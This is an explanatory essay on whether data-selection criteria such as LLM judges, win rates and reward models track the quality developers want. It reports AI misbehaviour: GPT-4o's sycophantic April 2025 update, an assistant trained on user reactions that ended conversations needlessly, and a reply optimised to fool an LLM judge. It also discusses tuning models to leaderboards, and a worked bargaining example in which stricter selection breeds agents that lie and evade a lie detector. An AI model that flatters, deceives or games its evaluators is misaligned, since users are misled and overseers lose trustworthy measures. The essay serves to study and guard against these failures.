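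Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tried to win comparisons with a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. Replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. But a reply optimised to confuse the judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. Its uncorrected win rate was 76.9%, so length control made the problem worse by giving credit for a short reply.

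A person would have rejected that reply at once, and ordinary data selection is unlikely to encounter one like it. The result matters more for reinforcement learning against an LLM judge, which searches much harder for whatever scores well. It is also a reason not to assume that a judge that is reliable on ordinary answers will be reliable on unusual ones.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Most of the judges in those experiments were GPT-4 models from 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges on several benchmarks, including JudgeBench, where one of the two answers is objectively correct, and MT-Bench, where the judge's choices are compared with human experts' preferences.

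| Judge | Released | Picked the correct answer | Agreed with human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 84.9% |

Judges have become much better at recognising correct answers, so repeating the wrong-fact experiment would probably produce a larger penalty. Their agreement with human preference has hardly changed, probably in part because people disagree with each other, which limits how far any judge can agree with them. A developer who validated judges only against human preference would see almost no difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

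The agreement figures are also inflated, because they leave out comparisons that people called a tie and because two judges will often agree by chance. Norman and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa on MT-Bench is 0.51.

The evidence on whether judges prefer longer answers is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length, with every correlation below 0.011. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same models and found a strong preference for longer answers in three of them. The answers in each of Soumik's pairs had matching content, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the first kind of answer minus the share for the second.

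| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik's test is more direct, though it has only 50 pairs for length. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so other differences could hide a preference for padding. Their correlations are also suspiciously close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, so their calculation may have cancelled part of the effect.

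Formatting now looks like a bigger problem than length. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is very small, but the gap suggests that a developer who selects data with these judges would get more bullet points than users want.

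Some newer reward models may even be biased against length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. An older model chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was verbose (56% to 71%). Correcting for length raised the newer models' accuracy on verbose correct solutions to between 70% and 81%. The older model's accuracy on them fell from 84% to 47%, close to chance, so its higher score had come from a preference for long answers.

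Judges of other media have similar biases. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images favour whichever answer looks more informative. Their accuracy was above 65% when that cue was misleading in 32% of comparisons, but only slightly above chance when it was misleading in half. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that judges of spoken answers preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. This barely changed the ranking of models, because ties were only about 20% of the data and the preference didn't favour particular models.

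This last result shows why a bias may matter more for choosing training data than for ranking models. If every model sometimes writes long answers, a preference for length can cancel out in the ranking, but a developer who keeps the winner of each pair will still end up with longer training examples.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert's *Lecture 9* reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, and GPT-4o replied that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

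OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI combines several rewards in reinforcement learning, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

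OpenAI then tested the new model in four ways before release. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, mainly for harm from malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' concerns and released the model.

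User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. The A/B test couldn't be an independent measure, because people who enjoy flattery when they rate single answers will probably enjoy it in a trial too. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy, but it still measures what users like.

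The episode is good evidence that a model can do well with real users and still have a serious fault, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs data. Lambert suggests, as an intuition, that reinforcement learning improves whichever reward is easiest to raise.

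*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a better-controlled test of rewards from users. Researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of a chat product would leave a "Love" reaction. They trained versions of the assistant with no, moderate or heavy weight on that prediction, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

Increasing the weight produced more Love reactions, as intended, but the version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This may be because people are more likely to leave a Love reaction on a warm goodbye, but the researchers found the habit by reading conversations and did not test its cause. Because they varied the weight deliberately, the link between the reward and the side effect is clearer here than in the GPT-4o case. The moderate version would also have been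 reasonable to release, so the experiment supports limited use of such feedback.

### Choosing a model by its leaderboard score

A high place on Arena brings publicity, so developers have a reason to select models for it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which had models on Arena and had asked the operators why one of them appeared in so few comparisons.

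Picking the best of many scores raises the published score partly through luck, since even identical models get slightly different scores. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got ratings of 1069 and 1052. They also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

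Arena replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and that the ratings of 1069 and 1052 were within each other's margin of error. It estimated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. Arena seems to be right that luck adds little, since a rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high.

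Second, the versions can really differ, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. The gap is a little over two standard errors and corresponds to the first version winning about 55% of the time. Arena's operators see this as the system working properly because it helps developers find their best model, which is true if "best" means the one Arena's voters prefer.

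Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had a rating of 1417, second on Arena's leaderboard, but the score belonged to an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation. Lambert describes that version's answers as long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The released version later ranked far lower. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to people, and that they had changed their rules.

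Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data by raising its share of the training data from none to 70% while keeping the amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The operators fairly object that this benchmark uses an LLM judge instead of people, which limits the claim. The experiment still usefully complements the observations, because it changed only the data.

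Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses some of these criticisms. A model that was tested before release now has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, and a developer that offers early public access must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But developers can still test several versions, and the scores of those they don't release remain private, although Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published.

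### What users choose is part of the goal

Unlike a quality classifier's score, a win rate measures something developers want for its own sake. If people prefer one answer because it is clearer or more pleasant to read, the model has given them something of value. Arena's operators, quoted in The Decoder, call it a positive thing when testing helps models suit millions of people. Even Singh and colleagues say in their conference slides that large-scale evaluation by users can be valuable when done right.

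Lambert similarly argues that style matters because it affects how easily a reader can use the information, though early critics dismissed preference training as "just style transfer". In Lambert's examples, models tended to answer in one block of prose before preference training, and afterwards gave the same facts with a definition first, followed by headings and lists. Such training may explain some of the preference for formatting that Soumik measured. Formatting helps in many answers but becomes a fault when a model uses it everywhere.

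The alternatives to win rates also miss a lot. Tests of knowledge and mathematics don't measure whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, and users who vote on answers to their own questions know things about their needs that no outside judge does. Win rates are least reliable when the person choosing can't check a claim, or when the harm comes later, as with flattery.

A model's win rate can rise without its other abilities getting worse. Feuer and colleagues found that preference training lowered knowledge scores, but Lambert reports that in the later Tülu 3 models it improved mathematics, coding and instruction following as well as conversation. When win rates and other abilities conflicted, Olmo 3's developers released a version that scored higher in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of versions that LLM judges rated higher.

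## How to test whether a criterion tracks the quality wanted

Seven tests can show whether a criterion selects for the quality a developer wants. Five need only the candidate examples, their scores and careful grading. The other two require training models, which costs far more, but they measure how the selection affects a model.

### 1. Measure the target independently

The developer first defines the target quality precisely enough that two graders would apply it the same way. "Honest" is too vague, but a grader can check whether a player said anything that contradicts the player's private instructions. People who know the subject then grade a sample of examples without seeing the criterion's scores.

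A developer who grades 400 examples can estimate a share near 20% to within about 4 percentage points. But if a fault appears in only 1 of every 1,000 examples, the developer must grade about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

A cheap judge can reduce the number of expert grades needed. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five chat systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5 as the expensive grader. They fitted a curve that converts the cheap judge's score, adjusted for answer length, into the grade GPT-5 would probably give. With GPT-5 grades for only 5% of the prompts, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost. The 95% confidence intervals based on the judge's raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

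The curve can fail on a new system, so Landesberg and Narayan checked it against a few fresh grades for each new system. It held for three systems but badly overrated a fourth, which they had set up to be unhelpful. Selected examples can differ from the original pool in the same way, so a developer should repeat this check after each round of selection.

### 2. Check the link among the examples that would be kept

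A random sample provides little evidence about a strict filter. If the developer keeps the top 1%, a random sample of 500 contains about five examples that would pass. The developer should therefore grade a few hundred more from above the proposed cutoff and check whether quality still rises with the score there.

Correlation can mislead among the top-scoring examples, because it shrinks when scores lie close together. If score and quality are jointly normal, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.5 has a correlation of only 0.23 among the top tenth of scores, but quality still rises by the same amount per point of score. The warning sign is a slope that flattens or turns negative near the top.

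This test would catch the rare bad output in Gans's example, which a random sample misses, but not a trait that the target leaves out, such as lying, if the developer asked only for skill.

### 3. Compare kept and discarded data

To check whether a filter also selects for unwanted traits, the developer lists those traits and has graders look for them in both the kept and the discarded examples. If the filter keeps a share p of the pool, it raises a trait's frequency by (1 − p) times the difference between the trait's frequencies in the kept and discarded examples. A filter that keeps a tenth of the data therefore raises the frequency by 90% of that difference.

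Comparing kept and discarded examples on a long list of traits produces false alarms. If the criterion has no effect on 40 of those traits, about two will still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so any surprising result needs to be checked on a second sample. With a short list, the comparison can miss traits nobody thought to include. Reading kept and discarded examples side by side can help find them, as can training a classifier to tell the two groups apart and looking at which features it uses.

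The comparison also misses traits that are common throughout the pool, such as the thoughts about passing tests in the special-casing experiment. A developer who expects this problem should compare the pool with examples from another source.

### 4. Adjust for luck, position, opponents and length

A high score may reflect the circumstances of an example more than what its author did. In games, the developer can compare players who had the same role and equally strong opponents, and average each player's results over many games to reduce luck. For text, the developer can compare documents of similar length and subject, or adjust for such differences with a regression, as length control does for judged win rates.

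If the link between score and quality disappears after adjustment for recorded circumstances, the criterion was mostly selecting for those circumstances. If the link remains, an unrecorded circumstance could still explain it. For instance, the developer might know each player's role but not which players had met before.

Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. For example, correcting for length can remove credit for useful information. Circumstances set before the example was produced, such as the role a player drew, are safer to adjust for than features of the example itself.

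### 5. Change one feature at a time

The developer takes real examples, edits one feature of each, and scores both versions. If graders find the two equally good but the score changes, the score responds to that feature independently of quality. One such test rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The opposite test is just as useful. The developer inserts an error, leaves the style unchanged, and checks whether the score falls.

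An edit often changes more than the developer intended, so the experiment needs a control, such as a rewrite in some other style. Even with a control, the experiment doesn't show how much the feature affects selection in practice. A score might respond strongly to sarcasm, but this would hardly change the selection from a pool with almost no sarcastic text.

### When changing a marker changes the outcome

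A criterion can pass all five of these tests and still fail to improve a model. Medicine has long faced a similar problem, because many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, a quicker result such as blood pressure or tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about. According to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, between 20% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. They warn that such trials can reveal too little about harms, because they tend to be smaller and shorter.

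The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a surrogate measure can mislead. After a heart attack, patients with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress those beats seemed likely to save lives. The trial took patients whose premature beats the drugs did suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The premature beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs more than doubled the death rate. *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium* gives a second example, the ILLUMINATE trial, in which higher HDL ("good") cholesterol was associated with more deaths.

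The statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria for a valid surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice this requires three things:

- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- For patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment they received gives no further information about the outcome.
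- Any effect of treatment on the surrogate brings an effect on the outcome.

In data selection, the middle condition requires two models with equal proxy scores to be equally good, whatever data they were trained on. A model that scores well because of the scorer's errors violates this condition.

Meeting the criteria doesn't prove that changing the surrogate will change the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore causes common to the surrogate and the outcome, such as a patient's general health. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) say the criteria remain important as ideas but have not led to convincing claims of surrogacy.

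Buyse and colleagues recommend also checking the association across many randomised trials, to see whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. In breast cancer, patients whose tumours disappeared after drug treatment before surgery had less than half the hazard of relapse or death of other patients. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on survival without relapse (95% interval 0% to 25%). Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in trials of another breast cancer treatment, where effects on it explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival (67% to 100%).

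One reason for the gap is that patients with milder disease do well on both measures, whatever the treatment. A treatment can also affect survival in other ways, such as through a toxic side effect, and doctors may treat patients more aggressively when the surrogate looks bad.

A surrogate that once predicted an outcome well can also become less reliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in treatments' effects on survival in an early analysis, but only 46% in a later one, after more treatments had become available for patients whose disease had progressed. Similarly, a criterion validated on last year's models may not track the quality wanted in newer ones.

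*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this idea to AI products. A judge may agree with people about single answers and rank models correctly, yet fail to predict whether a particular change to a system will help its users. Finding out whether it can predict this requires a record of how many past changes each affected both the judge's score and the real outcome. In data selection, each "trial" would be a comparison of models trained on different data.

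Noise in these records makes the link look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's illustrations, the proxy truly explains 60% of the variation in outcomes, but measurement error reduces the observed figure to 24%. The link can also be weak when measurement is precise, as Schultzberg found in 183 experiments from the archive of Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines on its readers. Under a decision rule fitted to those data, every change needed a live test, because the proxy was never reliable enough to use alone.

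### 6. Train matched models

Most developers don't have dozens of past trials, but they can run one. They train separate copies of the same model on equal amounts of data chosen by the criterion, data chosen at random, and data chosen by the opposite rule, then grade every copy with the independent measure.

The random arm separates the effect of selection from the effect of training. The opposite arm, which trains on the rejected data, makes a real effect easier to detect. If a filter keeps half the pool, selected and rejected data shift a trait by equal amounts in opposite directions relative to the random arm, so comparing them doubles the expected difference and needs about a quarter as many graded outputs. The opposite arm can also show that the criterion hardly matters, as it did for final scores when the rejected data were wrong-answer solutions.

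Each arm needs several runs. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that when billion-parameter models were trained on the same data with different random seeds, their accuracy could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. At a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 2.8 points with one run per arm. Three runs per arm reduce it to 1.6.

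Matched training still misses effects that appear later, such as the cheating that emerged during reinforcement learning in the number-puzzle experiments. If a developer plans a second stage of training, the comparison should include it.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Developers usually run these comparisons on small models, because training several full-size ones costs too much. Magnusson and colleagues tested this practice by training 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They checked how often the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size. With 150-million-parameter models, this happened about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

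An accuracy of 80% is useful for discarding poor data but less useful for choosing between collections that are close in quality. Twenty-five collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 decisions would be wrong, probably mostly between collections with similar results. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better with the same amount of compute.

The accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small runs were enough to predict results on ARC-Easy, which asks school science questions. HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations, took far more computing power to predict, and some other tasks were hard to predict at any size. The smallest runs predicted better when they were scored on the probability the model gave to the right answer instead of the number of right answers. With that change, five benchmarks became more than 80% predictable with 0.01%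 of the computing power of the full run.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a flaw in the usual way of comparing datasets by training small models on them. Researchers train every small model with the same settings to be fair, but the team that builds the final model tunes its settings to the chosen data. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, matters most. Raising it slightly reversed the ranking of two versions of one web dataset.

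Wang and colleagues ranked 23 datasets by training small models, then compared the ranking with results from larger models that they had tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when they trained the small models at ordinary learning rates, and above 0.92 at much lower rates. They recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Their explanation is that small steps measure how well the training text matches the test text, while larger steps add effects that depend on the particular model and settings.

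Both studies used models of at most about a billion parameters, and neither measured honesty or other behaviour. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that results from small models predicted those from larger ones well in their data-conditioning test with shuffled text, up to 1.3 billion parameters. A short run can still favour the wrong filter if the full run will be much longer. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text started out worst and eventually became best.

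### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model

When the criterion is a reward model, testing it directly would take less compute than training a model. Benchmarks do this by measuring how often it gives the highest score to the best of several answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on such a benchmark and the quality of the model it helps produce.

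The gap depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 outputs on seven other tests. Benchmark scores and best-of-16 results correlated at 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for choosing a best-of-n scorer, at least when n is 16.

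The benchmark score was a much worse guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores went with poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different family than the model in training, even if the reward model was among the top scorers. They conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for strong training.

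*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies one likely reason why benchmark results can be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. Benchmarks usually contain answers from other models, but in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only answers from the model being trained. A developer can reduce this mismatch by testing the reward model on answers from the model it will train.

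Checking the scorer's reasons may also help. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before their verdict. On one benchmark, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated only 0.37 with the quality of the models they trained, while a score that also considered the explanation correlated 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation, but the second score still distinguished among the same reward models. Correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons seem to be as unreliable here as correct answers reached through unsound working.

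### 7. Repeat at several strengths

A criterion that helps when the developer keeps half the data may do harm when the developer keeps only 1%. To check, the developer repeats the matched training at several cutoffs, with the same amount of data each time, and plots the independent measure against the strictness of the filter. The best cutoff is where the curve peaks. Because noise makes the peak uncertain, it is safer to choose the loosest filter that does about as well as the best one.

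For best-of-n, part of this test needs no training. The developer draws N outputs for a prompt once and ranks them by score. If a random n of them competed, the output ranked k-th from the bottom would win with probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the outputs' grades by these probabilities gives the expected quality for every n up to N. With 100 outputs, the top 20 account for about 90% of the wins at n = 10, so graders can spend most of their time on those.

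This test measures the quality of the selected outputs, which may differ from the quality of a model trained on them. The peak is also specific to one pool and one scorer. After a round of rejection fine-tuning, the model produces a different pool, so the developer has to find the peak again.

### From game records to a decision

An invented example shows how to use the tests together. A developer wants a model that bargains skilfully and honestly, and has 40,000 transcripts, one for each player in 20,000 games between a buyer and a seller. The proxy is each player's share of the money. The player with the larger share wins, and sellers win 70% of games.

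Experts who can see both players' private instructions grade 400 winning and 400 losing transcripts. They judge 46% of the winners and 33% of the losers to be both skilful and honest, so the proxy looks useful. They then grade 200 more transcripts from the top 5% by score and judge only 37% of them to be both skilful and honest, which is a reason to distrust a strict filter.

Next, the developer compares lying among winners and losers, first overall and then by role.

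| Transcripts with a lie | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 84 of 280 (30%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Buyers | 18 of 120 (15%) | 28 of 280 (10%) |
| All | 102 of 400 (25.5%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |

Winners lied 12.5 points more than losers. But sellers both lie more and win more, so part of that gap comes from their role. The gap is 10 points in one role and 5 in the other, an average of 7.5. From here on, the developer selects equal numbers of buyers and sellers.

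To see whether lying itself wins games, the developer finds 1,000 moments when a player invented a rival offer. A model plays out the rest of each game twice, once with the lie and once without it. Players win 58% of the games with the lie and 50% without it. Lying therefore helps, at least against that model, so stricter selection will probably bring in more of it.

The developer now trains models on sets of 2,000 transcripts, with three runs for each set. One extra set contains only winners' transcripts in which a program found no lies. The program compares each statement with the player's private instructions, and it catches 80% of lies with no false alarms. Experts grade 600 new games for each set.

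| Training set | Games won | Lied | Skilful and honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers | 43% | 15% | 34% |
| Random | 50% | 19% | 40% |
| Winners | 56% | 23% | 46% |
| Top fifth | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Top twentieth | 63% | 41% | 36% |
| Winners, detected lies removed | 55% | 5% | 56% |

Training on the top twentieth produces the most wins but a lower score on the target than training on random data. The developer chooses the winners with detected lies removed, which lowers the win rate by 8 points but raises the target score by 20. Grading the six sets takes 600 hours at ten minutes per game, which helps explain why developers often skip this step.

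### When the independent measure is also wrong

Expert graders make mistakes too, so the independent measure is itself a proxy. It might seem that testing one proxy against another achieves nothing, but the covariance identity shows when it works. If the measure equals the target plus an error e, then selection appears to shift the target by

Cov(w, target) / E[w] + Cov(w, e) / E[w]

The second term, the distortion, is zero if the graders' errors are unrelated to what the filter keeps, however large those errors are. A weakness shared by the graders and the scorer, such as overrating confident prose, keeps it from being zero.

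Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.1 with the target and 0.2 with the graders' error, and the target and the error have equal variance. If all three are jointly normal, keeping the top-scoring tenth of the data raises the target by 0.18 standard deviations, but the graders will report a gain of 0.53.

Shared weaknesses can even reverse a comparison between models, as Schultzberg shows for LLM judges. For example, suppose a model trained on random data gives good answers 60% of the time, and one trained on selected data does so 55% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of good answers from either model. It accepts 10% of the first model's bad answers but 30% of the second's, because selection has made the second model's mistakes more convincing. The judge therefore accepts 58% of the first model's answers and 63% of the second's, so the worse model scores higher. Adding test questions makes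 these estimates more precise but doesn't correct the error.

A developer should look for a measure likely to fail in different ways from the score. Graders who have an answer key or the players' private instructions can catch errors that a scorer reading only the text would miss. A second LLM judge is a weaker check because it may have learned similar preferences. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 as their expensive grader, so their results show that a cheap judge can be calibrated to GPT-5's judgments, which may not reflect what users need.

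Two measures are still informative when they disagree, as perceived honesty and broken commitments did for Cicero, because a developer with only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

### The cost of selecting on a check

The lie-detecting program in the bargaining example was a good check until the developer used it to choose training data. After filtering, about 5% of the remaining transcripts still contain lies, none of which the program can detect. If the model imitates these transcripts faithfully, it will lie in about 5% of its games, and the program will detect none of those lies. The developer knows the true rate only because experts graded the games separately.

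Selecting models with a test can still be worthwhile, even though the test can no longer serve as an independent check on them. Suppose a training method produces an honest model 20% of the time, and 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones pass the test. A model that passes is honest with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, and the developer needs about four training runs on average to get one that passes.

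Now suppose the developer trains on the test. This raises the share of honest models to 50%, but it also teaches dishonest models to pass, so 95% of honest models and 60% of dishonest ones now pass. A model that passes has a 61% chance of being honest, which is slightly worse than before, though the developer needs far fewer runs. If training had raised the share of honest models to 70%, that chance would be 79%, and training on the test would have been the better choice.

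The developer's mistaken confidence may do more harm. If half the models are honest, the test's old pass rates imply that a model that passes has a 90% chance of being honest, but the true chance is 61%. To learn the new pass rates, the developer needs another check that was not used in training.

A check can lose value even when no model is trained on it, if developers keep choosing whatever scores best. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on the original RewardBench with their scores on a new version the team had built. The scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

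Schultzberg describes a related problem with using a score to decide which changes to release. Once a team releases high-scoring changes without a live test, it stops learning whether high scores still lead to good outcomes. The remedy is to test a random share of them live anyway. The equivalent in data selection is to have experts grade a random sample of what each new filter keeps, and to occasionally train a model on randomly chosen data, even when the criterion has worked well so far.
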